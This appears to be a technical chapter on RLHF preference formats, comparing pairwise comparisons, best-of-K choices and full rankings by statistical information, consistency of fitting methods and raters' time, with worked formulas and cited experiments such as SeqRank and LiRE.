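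Asking raters to explain their choices may not expose rating errors. Wu had 50 people choose between AI replies, then sometimes swapped in the reply they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

### One mistake, several wrong pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs can turn one misjudgement into several wrong training labels. If the rater misses what is good about clip A, the best of four, and ranks the clips B, C, D, A, three of the six pairs are wrong: A–B, A–C and A–D.

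A program that treats the six pairs as independent will be too sure of its result. For clips of nearly equal reward, the amount of overlap follows from the Plackett–Luce model. If A beats B in a ranking, A has probably also ranked high overall, so it is more likely to beat C. The correlation between these two results is 1/3. Statisticians adjust for related observations with the design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to raters who share working conditions:

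$$D=1+(n-1)\rho$$

Here n is the number of related observations and ρ is the correlation between them. Clip A appears in three pairs, so n = 3, and with ρ = 1/3, D = 1 + 2 × 1/3 = 1.67. Dividing the six pairs by 1.67 gives 3.6. A ranking of four similar clips, split into six pairs, therefore gives about as much information about the gaps between the clips as 3.6 separate comparisons, even if the rater is no noisier when ranking than when comparing pairs.

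Errors cluster less when the clips differ clearly. For clips worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a rater with β = 1, three or more of the six pairs are wrong in 9% of rankings, compared with 7% if the rater judged each pair independently. The average number of wrong pairs is about 1.1 in both cases. Errors would cluster more if raters overlooked whole clips, which the model does not include.

Correlated pairs can lead a neural network to memorise a ranking instead of learning what made one option better. Lambert reports that the InstructGPT researchers found their reward model overfit when they mixed pairs from the same ranking into the wider dataset, so they kept all the pairs from one prompt together and averaged their contributions. Without averaging, a ranking of nine answers, which contains 36 pairs, would have six times the influence of a ranking of four.

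*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs in each training step. Even with the pairs grouped by prompt, going through the data more than once quickly led to overfitting.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar failure with scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses. When the researchers included pairs implied by other pairs (if the first hypothesis beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third), accuracy was near 90% on the training data but below 60% on new data, so they left those pairs out.

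Averaging the pairs from a ranking stops that ranking from having too much influence, but it does not correct the rater's mistake. If the rater wrongly put A last, the average still lowers the reward for A. Whether splitting rankings into pairs is a valid way to fit the reward is a separate statistical question.

### Rankings of three, four and five images

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) studies how the number of options in a comparison affects a robot trained on the ratings. The rater was a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which ranked images of a simulated robot arm by how close the arm was to opening a drawer, closing a door or pressing a button. Each option was a single image, so the model did not have to follow or remember any movement.

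For each task, the researchers compared pairs with rankings of three, four and five images. They fitted the rankings in two ways, with the Plackett–Luce formula and by splitting them into pairs. For every method, they collected four answers in each of 182 rounds, 728 in total, and chose the images at random from everything recorded so far. They trained five robots per method from different random starting points (seeds) and tested each robot 20 times.

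The table shows the percentage of successful attempts, with the standard error across the five seeds. The last row is for robots trained on the task's true reward.

| Training data | Button Press | Door Close | Drawer Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, K = 2 | 38 ± 16 | 39 ± 21 | 89 ± 5 |
| Split rankings, K = 3 | 36 ± 13 | 44 ± 19 | 83 ± 3 |
| Split rankings, K = 4 | 45 ± 8 | 52 ± 16 | 84 ± 9 |
| Split rankings, K = 5 | 7 ± 4 | 47 ± 22 | 89 ± 7 |
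| Plackett–Luce, K = 3 | 22 ± 6 | 40 ± 16 | 74 ± 11 |
| Plackett–Luce, K = 4 | 41 ± 18 | 48 ± 19 | 86 ± 4 |
| Plackett–Luce, K = 5 | 26 ± 6 | 54 ± 13 | 81 ± 10 |
| True reward | 88 ± 8 | 100 ± 0 | 86 ± 10 |

On Button Press, success fell from 45% with four images to 7% with five when using split rankings, and from 41% to 26% with Plackett–Luce. This is what one would expect if the model made more mistakes when ranking five images and splitting the rankings spread each mistake over several pairs. On Door Close, success fell only from 52% to 47% with split rankings, and rose from 48% to 54% with Plackett–Luce.

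Chance could explain much of this. With Plackett–Luce and four images, the five robots pressed the button successfully 35%, 95%, 0%, 5% and 70% of the time. A paired test on the published results gives p = 0.36 for the fall from 41% to 26%. It gives p = 0.007 for the fall from 45% to 7%, but the experiment has 18 possible comparisons between ranking sizes, and correcting for all of them raises that p-value to about 0.13.

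Katkuri and colleagues tested whether Plackett–Luce did better than splitting at the same ranking size. The only significant difference, for five images on Button Press (26% against 7%, p = 0.045), was no longer significant after they corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.405).

They also give no figures for how accurately the model ranked the images. The fall on Button Press could therefore come from worse rankings, from the way the program fitted them or from unlucky training runs. Worse rankings are plausible because the model had to judge how much of a short grey shaft was still visible, and its instructions required a complete ranking even when differences were subtle. With five random images, some were probably almost identical.

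The choice of images may matter more than their number. In a small follow-up on Drawer Open, the model ranked three images (K = 3) once per round. Robots succeeded 27% of the time when the system drew the images at random and 93% when it picked them from different stages of the task, though each figure comes from only three seeds. Varied images are easier to rank and also give the program more information about the task, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer errors.

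## What a larger comparison adds when the rater's noise stays the same

If raters judge four clips as consistently as two, so that β does not change with K, each answer to a larger query gives the program more information about the reward. The gain is small if raters pick only the best clip and large if they rank all of them.

### Information about the weights of a reward

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer helps estimate an unknown number. If each answer carries Fisher information I about a weight in the reward, the best estimate from n answers has a standard error of about 1/√(nI) when n is large. Doubling the information per answer therefore halves the number of answers needed to reach the same standard error.

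Take a reward with one feature, R(ξ) = wφ(ξ), where φ might be speed and w is its unknown weight. If the rater picks clip i as the best of K, the slope of the log-probability of that pick with respect to w is β(φ_i − φ̄). Here φ̄ is the average feature of the K clips, with each clip weighted by p_i, its chance of being picked. Fisher information is the average square of this slope:

$$I=\beta^2\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\,(\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2$$

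This is β² times the variance of the feature among the clips on the screen. When the rewards are nearly equal, every p_i is close to 1/K. If the system also draws the clips at random from a collection in which φ has variance σ², the K values vary around their own average by σ²(K−1)/K on average, so

$$I_{\text{choice}}=\beta^2\sigma^2\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

A ranking consists of K − 1 picks, the first from K clips and the last from two. In the Plackett–Luce model the information from these picks adds up:

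$$I_{\text{ranking}}=\beta^2\sigma^2\sum_{m=2}^{K}\frac{m-1}{m}=\beta^2\sigma^2\,(K-H_K),\qquad H_K=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K$$

With several features, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, but the factors (K−1)/K and K − H_K stay the same. In the table, β and σ are both 1.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K choice | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ranking | 0.50 | 1.17 | 1.92 |
| Pairwise comparisons that one choice is worth | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
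| Pairwise comparisons that one ranking is worth | 1 | 2.33 | 3.83 |

A best-of-K choice gains little because the rater picks one winner and leaves the other clips unordered. Its factor stays below 1, compared with 1/2 for a pairwise comparison, so even choosing the best of a hundred clips is worth less than two pairwise comparisons. In a ranking, the rater also orders the remaining clips. The Kth clip adds (K−1)/K to the ranking's total, which is worth nearly two pairwise comparisons when K is large.

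These ratios apply to clips of nearly equal reward. If the four clips have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, picking the best gives about 2.0 times as much information about w as comparing two of them chosen at random, and ranking all four gives about 4.5 times as much.

The ratios also assume that the clips are chosen at random, which accounts for part of the gain. Two random clips are often too similar to reveal much, whereas a larger set usually includes some that differ. Suppose φ runs from −1 to 1 and the system can choose which clips to show. A pair from opposite ends then gives information of β². Choosing the best of four clips, two from each end, also gives β², so it has no advantage over the pair. Ranking those four clips gives 2.56β², or 2.56 times as much as the pair, compared with the ratio of 3.83 in the table.

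### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have tried to prove that larger queries help, and their early results seemed to point the other way. Zhu and colleagues analysed a fixed dataset of n rankings and a reward with d features. They showed that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma^2 n}}\ \text{ for full rankings,}\qquad C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\ \text{ for split pairs}$$

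C is a constant, and γ, which differs between the two results, depends on how large the rewards can be. Both formulas leave out a small term that stabilises the fit. Both errors shrink to zero as n grows, but going from K = 2 to K = 4 quadruples the first error limit and does not improve the second.

These are upper bounds on the error, and a loose proof can make a good method look poor. Zhu and colleagues say the dependence on K in their bounds is probably loose. They also prove that with enough data the full-ranking fit has a smaller variance than the split-pair fit, which we would not expect from the first two results. Their formula for the full-ranking fit's variance agrees with K − H_K for similar clips, after halving a sum that counts every pair twice.

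More options per query also do not help with behaviours that the dataset hardly covers. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which a system that takes the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 units on average, however many comparisons it has. They avoid this by penalising actions that the data hardly cover. The same failure can occur with larger queries.

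Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a limit that does improve with K. In each of T rounds, their algorithm receives a situation, such as a prompt, and chooses a set S_t of at most K options for a rater to rank. It starts with the pair it is most uncertain about and adds options one at a time, as long as the average uncertainty of the set doesn't fall. After T rounds, the average reward it loses compared with the best possible policy is at most of the order of

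$$\frac{d}{T}\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|S_t|}}$$

where |S_t| is the number of options in round t. If every set has K options, this becomes d/√(KT), so four options require half as many rounds as two. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can lose less than the order of d/(K√T), which would allow four options to cut the number of rounds to a quarter at most.

| Result | Limit on the error or loss, by query size and number of answers |
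|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, full rankings | K²√(d/T) |
| Two later results that Lee and colleagues list | K³d/√T |
| Lee and colleagues, upper limit | d/√(KT) |
| Lee and colleagues, lower limit | d/(K√T) |

The table leaves out logarithms and terms that depend on the size of the rewards, and the results do not all measure the same kind of error. The last two rows differ by a factor of √K. Fisher information suggests that the upper limit has the right rate. A ranking has K − 1 picks, and each provides at most β² times the largest possible variance of the features in information. The total therefore grows at most in proportion to K, and the error can fall no faster than 1/√K. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar rate for a recommendation system that learns many users' tastes at once, where ranking k items reduces the number of samples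 needed by a factor of about k.

The upper limit has a second term, d²K⁴e^{6B}/T, where B is the maximum size of the weights. This term shrinks faster than the first as T grows, but it is much larger when T is small. With five features, four options and B = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below the first term only after about a trillion rankings. Lee and colleagues also prove a version for split pairs in which the second term is smaller by a factor of K⁴, but it still takes about 16 million rankings to fall below the first. No project with human raters will collect that many, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that larger queries help with a realistic number of rankings.

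Their simulations are more relevant to small budgets. With five features and 100 possible actions, the loss after 200 rounds fell as the maximum query size rose from 2 to 10. Choosing good options also reduced the loss compared with drawing them at random. With K = 5 options in each case, the average loss fell from 0.08 to 0.04 with full rankings and from 0.07 to 0.02 with split pairs.

Lee and colleagues also found that larger queries helped on two datasets of written answers, with K between 2 and 7. A computer again generated the rankings, using a reward model as the true reward. The simulated rater had the same β for every K, so these experiments show how much the program gains from longer rankings, but not whether people could provide them without becoming noisier.

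### Splitting rankings without distorting the reward

A fitting method is consistent if its estimates approach the true reward as the number of answers grows. Splitting a ranking into all K(K−1)/2 pairs is consistent under the Plackett–Luce model, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry formula. The pairs within a ranking are not independent, but this affects only the estimate's precision.

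For clips of nearly equal reward that the system draws at random, the information that remains after splitting is

$$\beta^2\sigma^2\,\frac{3K(K-1)}{4(K+1)}$$

This gives 1.13 for three clips and 1.80 for four, compared with 1.17 and 1.92 for the full-ranking fit. Splitting keeps 96% of the information at K = 3 and 94% at K = 4. At K = 9, the longest ranking used for InstructGPT, it keeps 88%, and for very long rankings about 75%.

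Most of this loss comes from giving every pair the same weight. The first pick from four clips produces three pairs and the last produces only one, so the first pick has three times the influence on the fit, although it carries only 1.5 times the information. Dividing each pair's weight by the number of clips the rater was choosing from corrects this. For clips of similar reward, the split fit is then as precise as the full one.

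Some other ways of splitting are not consistent. One is to keep only neighbours in the ranking, such as A over B and B over C, and leave out A over C because the other two imply it. This fails because whether two clips end up as neighbours depends on the rater's answer. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Among the rankings in which A and B are neighbours, A comes first 70% of the time, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula gives 73%. For A and C, the figure is 81% rather than 88%, because the most common ranking, A over B over C, is excluded. A program that fits these neighbouring pairs learns a gap of 0.76 between A and B and 0.84 between B and C, although both gaps are 1, and more rankings do not bring the estimates closer to the true values.

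| Pairs kept from a ranking | Consistent? | Information kept at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | Yes | 94% |
| All pairs, weighted by the number of clips on offer | Yes | About 100% |
| Only the top clip against each of the others | Yes | 39% |
| Only neighbours | No | – |

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, the split version did slightly better than the full one, although the theory favours the full fit when there is plenty of data. They attribute this to how each version chooses which options to show, not to the fit. The full version chooses by averaging over possible rankings, and it can only approximate that average, while the split version can calculate its equivalent exactly.

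All the consistent methods rely on the Plackett–Luce formula. If raters depart from it by treating near-copies as one option or favouring a compromise, the methods can produce different rewards. A researcher can check for this by comparing a full fit with a split fit. A difference too large to be chance would mean that the formula does not describe the raters.

### Separating groups of raters with different preferences

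Larger queries can also reveal something that pairs sometimes hide completely. Suppose half the raters want a robot to move fast and the other half want it to move slowly, with equal strength. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that every pairwise comparison will then come out at 50%, because

$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}=\tfrac12$$

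for any difference x between the two clips. If each rater answers one query, no number of answers can distinguish these two groups from a population that doesn't care about speed.

A choice among three clips can distinguish two equally sized groups with opposite preferences from raters who are indifferent. Suppose the fast, medium and slow clips have rewards of 2, 0 and −2 for the first group and the reverse for the second. With β = 1, the fast and slow clips each get 44% of the choices and the medium clip gets 12%, whereas indifferent raters would choose each clip a third of the time. If the groups had weaker preferences, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the medium clip would get 24%, so we can also infer the strength of their preferences from the shares.

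Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier theorem from economics to show that one best-of-three choice per rater can recover the whole distribution of preferences under mild conditions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, and the sets of three must vary enough, so showing the same three clips repeatedly would not be enough. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, gives the general limit that rankings of n items cannot separate H groups if H is at least (n + 1)/2. Rankings of only three items in total therefore cannot separate two groups.

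Pairs can be more informative than this. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that pairs alone can separate two groups if there are at least five items, except in special cases such as when the groups are the same size and have exactly opposite preferences. Four items are too few because they give only six pairs to determine seven unknowns, which are three reward differences for each group and the share of raters in the first group. With five items, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns.

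The proof assumes unlimited data. Near a special case, such as a population split 51% to 49% between nearly opposite preferences, raters will still split close to 50-50 on every pair, and a program may need a very large number of answers to detect the groups.

Myers and colleagues used rankings of six clips for this reason. They rely on a theorem that guarantees that rankings of K clips can separate M groups whenever

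$$M\le\left\lfloor\frac{K-2}{2}\right\rfloor!$$

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For K = 4 or 5, rounding gives 1, and 1! = 1, so the theorem covers only one group. For K = 6, rounding gives 2, and 2! = 2, so six is the smallest size for which the theorem covers two groups. Eight clips are enough for up to six groups.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Zhang and colleagues show that rankings of four items can generally separate two groups, and so can best-of-three choices if there are at least four items in total. The six-clip rankings that Myers and colleagues asked for were therefore longer than two groups require, although they also wanted the extra information that six clips provide. In their simulations with 100 pairs of raters who had different rewards, the error of a two-reward model fell over the course of 15 rankings, while the typical error of a single-reward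 model barely changed.

Rankings help here partly because all the preferences in one ranking come from the same person at the same time. Pairwise answers can be linked in a similar way if the program records who gave them. Zhang and colleagues point out that some earlier methods used such records to separate groups, and Myers and colleagues suggest that a rater could build each ranking from several pairwise comparisons. The rater would then not have to see all the clips at once.

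Recording raters' names is not enough if a person's preferences change, as when a usually timid driver is in a hurry. A ranking avoids most of this problem because the rater makes it at one moment. But the methods for rankings and choices depend on the choice formula being right within each group. If the medium clip gains votes because people favour a compromise, the program may wrongly treat two opposed groups as one indifferent group.

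Separating groups can matter even when everyone will use the same robot. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* argues that the best single policy for a mixed population follows the average of the groups' rewards, and that finding it requires more information about the raters. A pairwise vote shows how many people prefer each option but not how strongly each group prefers it.

### Whether the noise really stays the same

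All these theorems assume that β is the same for every K. Zhu and colleagues mention an adjustable noise level in a footnote and then set it to 1. Because information is proportional to β², a modest fall in β can remove the advantage of a best-of-K choice. If β is 1 for pairs, a best-of-three choice gives less information than a pair once its β falls below 0.87, and a best-of-four choice does once its β falls below 0.82. For rankings, the thresholds are lower, at 0.65 for three clips and 0.51 for four. These figures are per answer and ignore the extra time a larger query takes.

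Noise that grows only towards the bottom of a ranking does less damage. If β is 1 for the first pick from four clips, 0.7 for the second and 0.5 for the third, as in the earlier example of a rater who becomes less careful, the total information is

$$0.75\times1^2+0.67\times0.7^2+0.50\times0.5^2=1.20$$

This is 37% less than with a constant β but still worth 2.4 pairwise comparisons, provided the program uses the right β for each pick.

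The theorems also assume that each pick is a fresh judgement, or equivalently that the rater misjudges every clip independently. Wang and colleagues show how an algorithm can use this assumption to reduce the number of queries. Their algorithm estimates a trajectory's reward by repeatedly comparing the trajectory with a fixed reference. Under the Plackett–Luce model, it can put K/2 copies of each of the two into a single ranking and treat the result as K/2 independent comparisons. The number of queries is then roughly inversely proportional to K, until K is large enough for one ranking to supply all the comparisons the algorithm needs.

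Wang and colleagues suspect that this independence is an artifact of the model. Suppose a query contains three copies of clip A and three of clip B, and A is better by one unit. With β = 1, the model predicts that the rater will rank all three copies of A above all three copies of B only 22% of the time. In practice, a rater who notices the duplicates will put all the copies of A together, above or below all the copies of B. The ranking then contains only one judgement, but the program counts it as three.

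Researchers don't normally show identical clips, but similar ones cause a milder form of the same problem. A rater who overlooks wobbling in the first pick may overlook it again in the second. The ranking of four would then be worth fewer than 3.83 separate comparisons, even if the rater chose the best clip as accurately as the model predicts. Separate pairs can share such mistakes too, but the system can assign those pairs to different raters, whereas a single rater makes every pick in a ranking.

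In the model, a rater who wrongly puts B above A is no more likely than usual to wrongly put D above C in the same ranking. Researchers could test this with human rankings of clips whose true order they know. They would have to compare one person's repeated rankings of the same four clips, because pooling careful and careless raters would make the two errors appear together even if each rater's errors were independent.

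## Whether larger comparisons repay the rater's time

A ranking of four clips can provide nearly as much information as four pairwise comparisons, but it wastes time if the rater could have compared five pairs in the same period. To choose between formats, a researcher needs to know how much the program learns per second of the rater's time, as well as per answer.

### The information rate

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use the information rate, which is the expected information from a query divided by the average time a rater takes to answer it:

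$$\text{information rate}=\frac{I(q,K)}{E[t(q,K)]}$$

Here q is the format of the query, I is the expected information in bits and E[t] is the average time in seconds.

They applied it to a program that learns to tell positive words from negative ones. In a choice query, the rater picks the most positive word in a list and labels it positive or negative. In a ranking query, the rater orders all the words and marks where the positive ones end. The researchers timed people on lists of two to eight words, and analysed data from 83 people for choices and 63 for rankings. They fitted a straight line to the times for each format:

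$$t_{\text{choice}}=4.01+0.63K,\qquad t_{\text{ranking}}=-0.32+4.41K$$

Choosing from four words therefore takes about 6.5 seconds and ranking them takes 17.3. Straight lines fitted the times better than the alternatives the researchers considered, a logarithmic curve for choices and a quadratic one for rankings. However, individual response times varied widely, and the number of words explained only 11% of the variation in choice times and 37% in ranking times.

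With these times, the information rate for choices was highest at three words. For rankings it kept rising up to ten words, the largest size considered, although nobody in the experiment had ranked more than eight. Rankings had a higher rate than choices at every size. The result depends on the interface, because under a different set of assumed times, choosing between two words gave the highest rate.

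The study took its times from people but simulated their answers. For each word on a list, the program drew a random score using the average and spread of existing human ratings. The spread did not depend on the list's length, so the simulated raters were just as consistent with ten words as with two. If people become less consistent as lists grow, the best list sizes will be smaller than the study suggests.

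The researchers do not report how accurate people were at each list size, and their five attention checks, such as "happy" against "sad", all had two words. Of the 101 people who took part, 18 are missing from the choice data and 38 from the ranking data, mainly because the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check. More people therefore seem to have made mistakes in the ranking format even with two words, though that format also required them to label both words.

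A higher information rate does not guarantee faster learning. The table shows the estimated total answering time needed to reach 75% accuracy, which is the number of simulated answers the program needed multiplied by the fitted time per answer.

| Query | Answers needed | Seconds per answer | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 minutes |
| Choose from four words and label one | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes |
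| Rank four words and label all | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needed less than half as many answers as choosing but took slightly longer overall. Both were much faster than labelling single words. The table has no row for choosing between two words, which would be equivalent to a pairwise comparison.

### Videos watched one after another

A person can read a word in a fraction of a second, so the fixed four seconds make up most of the time for a choice query. Watching a video takes as long as the video lasts. If raters watch clips one after another and decide immediately, the time per query is proportional to K, so a query with four clips takes twice as long as a pair.

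For clips of nearly equal reward, a best-of-K choice carries (K−1)/K units of Fisher information and a ranking carries K − H_K, as derived in the previous section. When each answer carries little information, the expected number of bits is roughly proportional to these values. Dividing them by K gives the information per clip watched, which the table compares with the value for a pair.

| | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 |
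|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K choice, information per second | 1 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Ranking, information per second | 1 | 1.56 | 1.92 |

Best-of-K choices provide less information per minute of viewing than pairs, even if the rater is equally consistent with both. Four clips take twice as long to watch as two, but picking the best of four provides only 1.5 times as much information.

Rankings do better than pairs unless the rater becomes much noisier. Because information is proportional to β², the two formats break even when

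$$\frac{\beta_K}{\beta_2}=\sqrt{\frac{t_K}{t_2}\times\frac{I_2}{I_K}}$$

where t_K is the time for a query of K clips and I_K is its information at β = 1. For a ranking of three clips this is √(1.5/2.33) = 0.80, and for four it is √(2/3.83) = 0.72. If β is 1 for pairs, ranking four clips is therefore worthwhile as long as β stays above 0.72. For best-of-K choices to break even, β would have to rise to 1.06 with three clips and 1.15 with four.

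These thresholds assume that the system draws clips at random, that their rewards are close, that β is the same for every pick and that the program knows β. They also assume that the rater spends no time on anything but watching. If any of this is wrong, rankings may lose some or all of their advantage:

- **Sorting and replays.** With two-second clips, a rater needs four seconds to watch a pair and eight to watch a set of four. Ranking the four is worth 3.83 pairs, or 15.3 seconds of pairwise work, so the rater has 7.3 seconds left for sorting and replays. If β drops to 0.8, the ranking is worth only 9.8 seconds, which leaves 1.8 seconds.
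- **Noisier lower ranks.** If β falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0.5 over the three picks, as in the earlier example, ranking four clips gives 1.2 times as much information per second as comparing pairs. Taking 20% longer would cancel the advantage.
- **Better-chosen pairs.** If the system can pick clips from opposite extremes, a ranking of four is worth only 2.56 pairs. The break-even β then rises from 0.72 to 0.88.

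In the word experiment, ranking four words took 3.3 times as long as choosing between two, compared with the twofold increase assumed for videos. At that ratio, ranking would be worthwhile only if β stayed above 0.93. The comparison is rough because the word queries also included labels, but it shows how much ranking time can matter.

Doubling K also need not double the watching time. Raters who see four clips side by side may recognise two failures at a glance and watch only the other two closely. This would save time, but it could lower β if they dismissed a good clip too early.

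### Answers that share a prompt

Raters of language models read a prompt before they compare the answers to it. They have to read it only once, however many answers there are. If reading the prompt takes a seconds and reading each answer takes c seconds, the total time is

$$t_K=a+cK$$

With the same β and answers of similar quality, choosing the best of three gives more information per second than a pairwise comparison when the prompt takes longer to read than one answer (a > c). Choosing the best of four beats a pairwise comparison when a > 2c, and beats best of three when a > 5c.

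In the word experiment, the fixed time was 6.4 times the time per extra word, so the same formula gives four as the best number of words to offer in each choice. This is close to the three that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues found with a more detailed calculation.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four answers, reasoning that raters would need to read the shared prompt only once. In one task, the model read a book extract of 32 to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and wrote continuations of 24 tokens. If reading time is proportional to length, an average extract takes about twice as long to read as one continuation. For the same reading time, choosing the best of four is then no better than a pairwise comparison, and choosing the best of three is only 7% better.

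Larger comparisons help more when the prompt is long. If a rater reads a 1,000-word article and its 100-word summaries at the same speed, choosing the best of four summaries would give 29% more information per second than comparing two. Ranking all four would give 3.3 times as much per second as comparing two, not counting the time spent sorting.

People who rate robot clips can also have reading to do before they compare them. If they must read a new scenario before each query, as in the household-robot study, extra clips add relatively little time. If the task stays the same throughout a session, they read the instructions only once, so the reading time hardly affects the choice between two clips and four.

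### Formats that laboratories have chosen

Developers of language models have used several formats, for different reasons.

| Project | Format | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work with GPT-2 (2019) | Best of four | Spread the cost of reading the prompt |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Rankings of four to nine | Collect comparisons faster |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Pairs | Cover more varied prompts |

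Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 best-of-four choices for each of two writing styles and 60,000 for summaries. They found it hard to check the quality of the labels because even careful raters disagreed. On two of the tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, while random guessing would produce 25% agreement. They agreed with hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on the other.

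*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's labelers agreed 73% of the time, presumably on pairs of answers. The lower figure for best-of-four choices does not show that people judge four answers less consistently. If one answer is better than three equally good alternatives, the standard choice formula implies that raters who agree on 60% of best-of-four choices would agree on about 83% of pairs that include the best answer and 50% of the other pairs, or 66% overall. The tasks and raters also differed, which could easily explain the remaining gap between 66% and 73%.

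Rankings also reduced the computation InstructGPT needed. The program scored each answer once and reused that score in every pair that included the answer, so nine answers needed nine scoring passes instead of one for each of the 36 pairs.

According to NewBeeNLP's *How Llama 2 Uses RLHF, PPO, Rejection Sampling, and Ghost Attention*, Meta used pairs for its language model Llama 2 to make the prompts as varied as possible. If raters have time to read 36 answers, they can cover 18 prompts with pairs but only four with rankings of nine. The formulas for information per second leave out this benefit because they treat every query as evidence about the same few weights. A reward model that has to judge answers on thousands of subjects may learn more from a new prompt than from another answer to an old one.

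Meta's researchers also used pairs to compare Llama 2 with rival models. In *Llama 2* (2023), they showed raters one answer from Llama 2 and one from another model, using more than 4,000 prompts. Pairs suit this purpose because they give a win rate against a particular rival, which is simple to interpret.

In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert describes pairwise preferences as the default for language models. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of five or eight points. An early Anthropic project used an eight-point scale but reduced each rating to a simple preference before training. ChatGPT has shown its users two answers and asked which they prefer. Image generators such as Midjourney show several images and record which one the user selects. This fits the argument about raters' time, since people can take in an extra image much faster than an extra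 page of text.

The leading laboratories disclose little about how they collect preferences, so it is hard to tell which formats they use now. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model had been released with both its complete human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The balance between human and AI raters is also unknown for the latest models. Companies regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so they have little reason to publish a comparison of formats even if they have run one.

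### Ordered lists built from pairwise questions

A system can also build a ranking by showing the rater two clips at a time and inferring the rest of the order. If a rater prefers slow hopping to standing still, and fast hopping to slow hopping, the system can infer that they prefer fast hopping to standing still.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, a method in which the rater compares each new clip with one they have already seen. That earlier clip is the most recent one in the sequential version and the best one so far in the root version.

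The sequential version produces an average of 1.39 training pairs per answer over a long series, and the root version produces nearly two. For the root version, the expected number of pairs from M clips is

$$2\left(M-\sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac1n\right)$$

Three clips, for example, require two answers and give 2.33 pairs on average. If the third clip beats the winner of the first comparison, the system can infer that it also beats the loser. If it does not, the order of the third clip and the earlier loser remains unknown.

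The inferred pairs add no information to the rater's answers. They may help a neural network learn from those answers, but they also repeat any mistakes in them. In the root version, every inferred pair puts a newer clip above an older one, so a system that showed clips from oldest to newest could make later behaviour look better than it is. Hwang and colleagues assume that the system draws clips at random, which avoids this problem.

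SeqRank may save more time by reusing clips. A hundred separate pairs contain 200 clips, while a hundred SeqRank answers need only 101. If raters remember the clip they have already seen, they watch about one new clip per answer instead of two. But in the root version, which compares each new clip with the best so far, the answers become more predictable as the best clip improves. After ten clips in random order, the next one has only a one in eleven chance of being the best so far.

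With simulated raters and the same number of answers, the root version raised the total reward across five movement tasks by 29% compared with separate pairs. Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from one task, a four-legged robot learning to walk. Across six object-handling tasks, average success was 66% with separate pairs, 67% with the sequential version, and 82% with the root version.

Hwang and colleagues also tested SeqRank with 35 people. Five trained simulated robots from scratch with 200 answers, and their robots earned 48% more reward with the root version than with separate pairs. The other 30 gave 20 answers each to adjust already trained robots. On a five-point scale of satisfaction, where higher scores also meant less stress, participants gave average ratings of 2.2 for separate pairs, 3.0 for the sequential version and 3.9 for the root version. Participants said it was convenient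 to compare each new clip with their favourite. Keeping one familiar clip on the screen can therefore make the work easier without changing K.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further with LiRE, a method that builds a complete ranked list. It places each new clip by binary search. The rater first compares the new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Three answers are enough to place a clip in a list of seven. If the rater says that two clips are equally good, they share a rank.

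By default, LiRE uses 100 answers to build each list. In the experiments, this placed about 47 clips in roughly nine groups and produced about 11 training pairs per answer. A hundred answers about separate pairs would have covered 200 clips, so LiRE provides more information about how clips compare but covers less variety.

Part of LiRE's success came from a different choice formula. It replaces the exponential in the Bradley–Terry model with the reward itself:

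$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{R(A)}{R(A)+R(B)}$$

The rewards must be positive. Choi and colleagues tested the list and the formula separately on four object-handling tasks, with 500 simulated answers for each. The table shows their average success rates.

| Choice formula | Separate pairs | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 30% | 40% |
| Linear | 49% | 73% |

The ranked list helped with both formulas, but changing the formula also helped when the pairs were separate. Comparing LiRE with a standard pairwise method would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the list. When both methods used the linear formula on a larger set of object-handling tasks, LiRE's average success rate was 75% with 500 answers and 83% with 1,000, compared with 62% and 67% for SeqRank.

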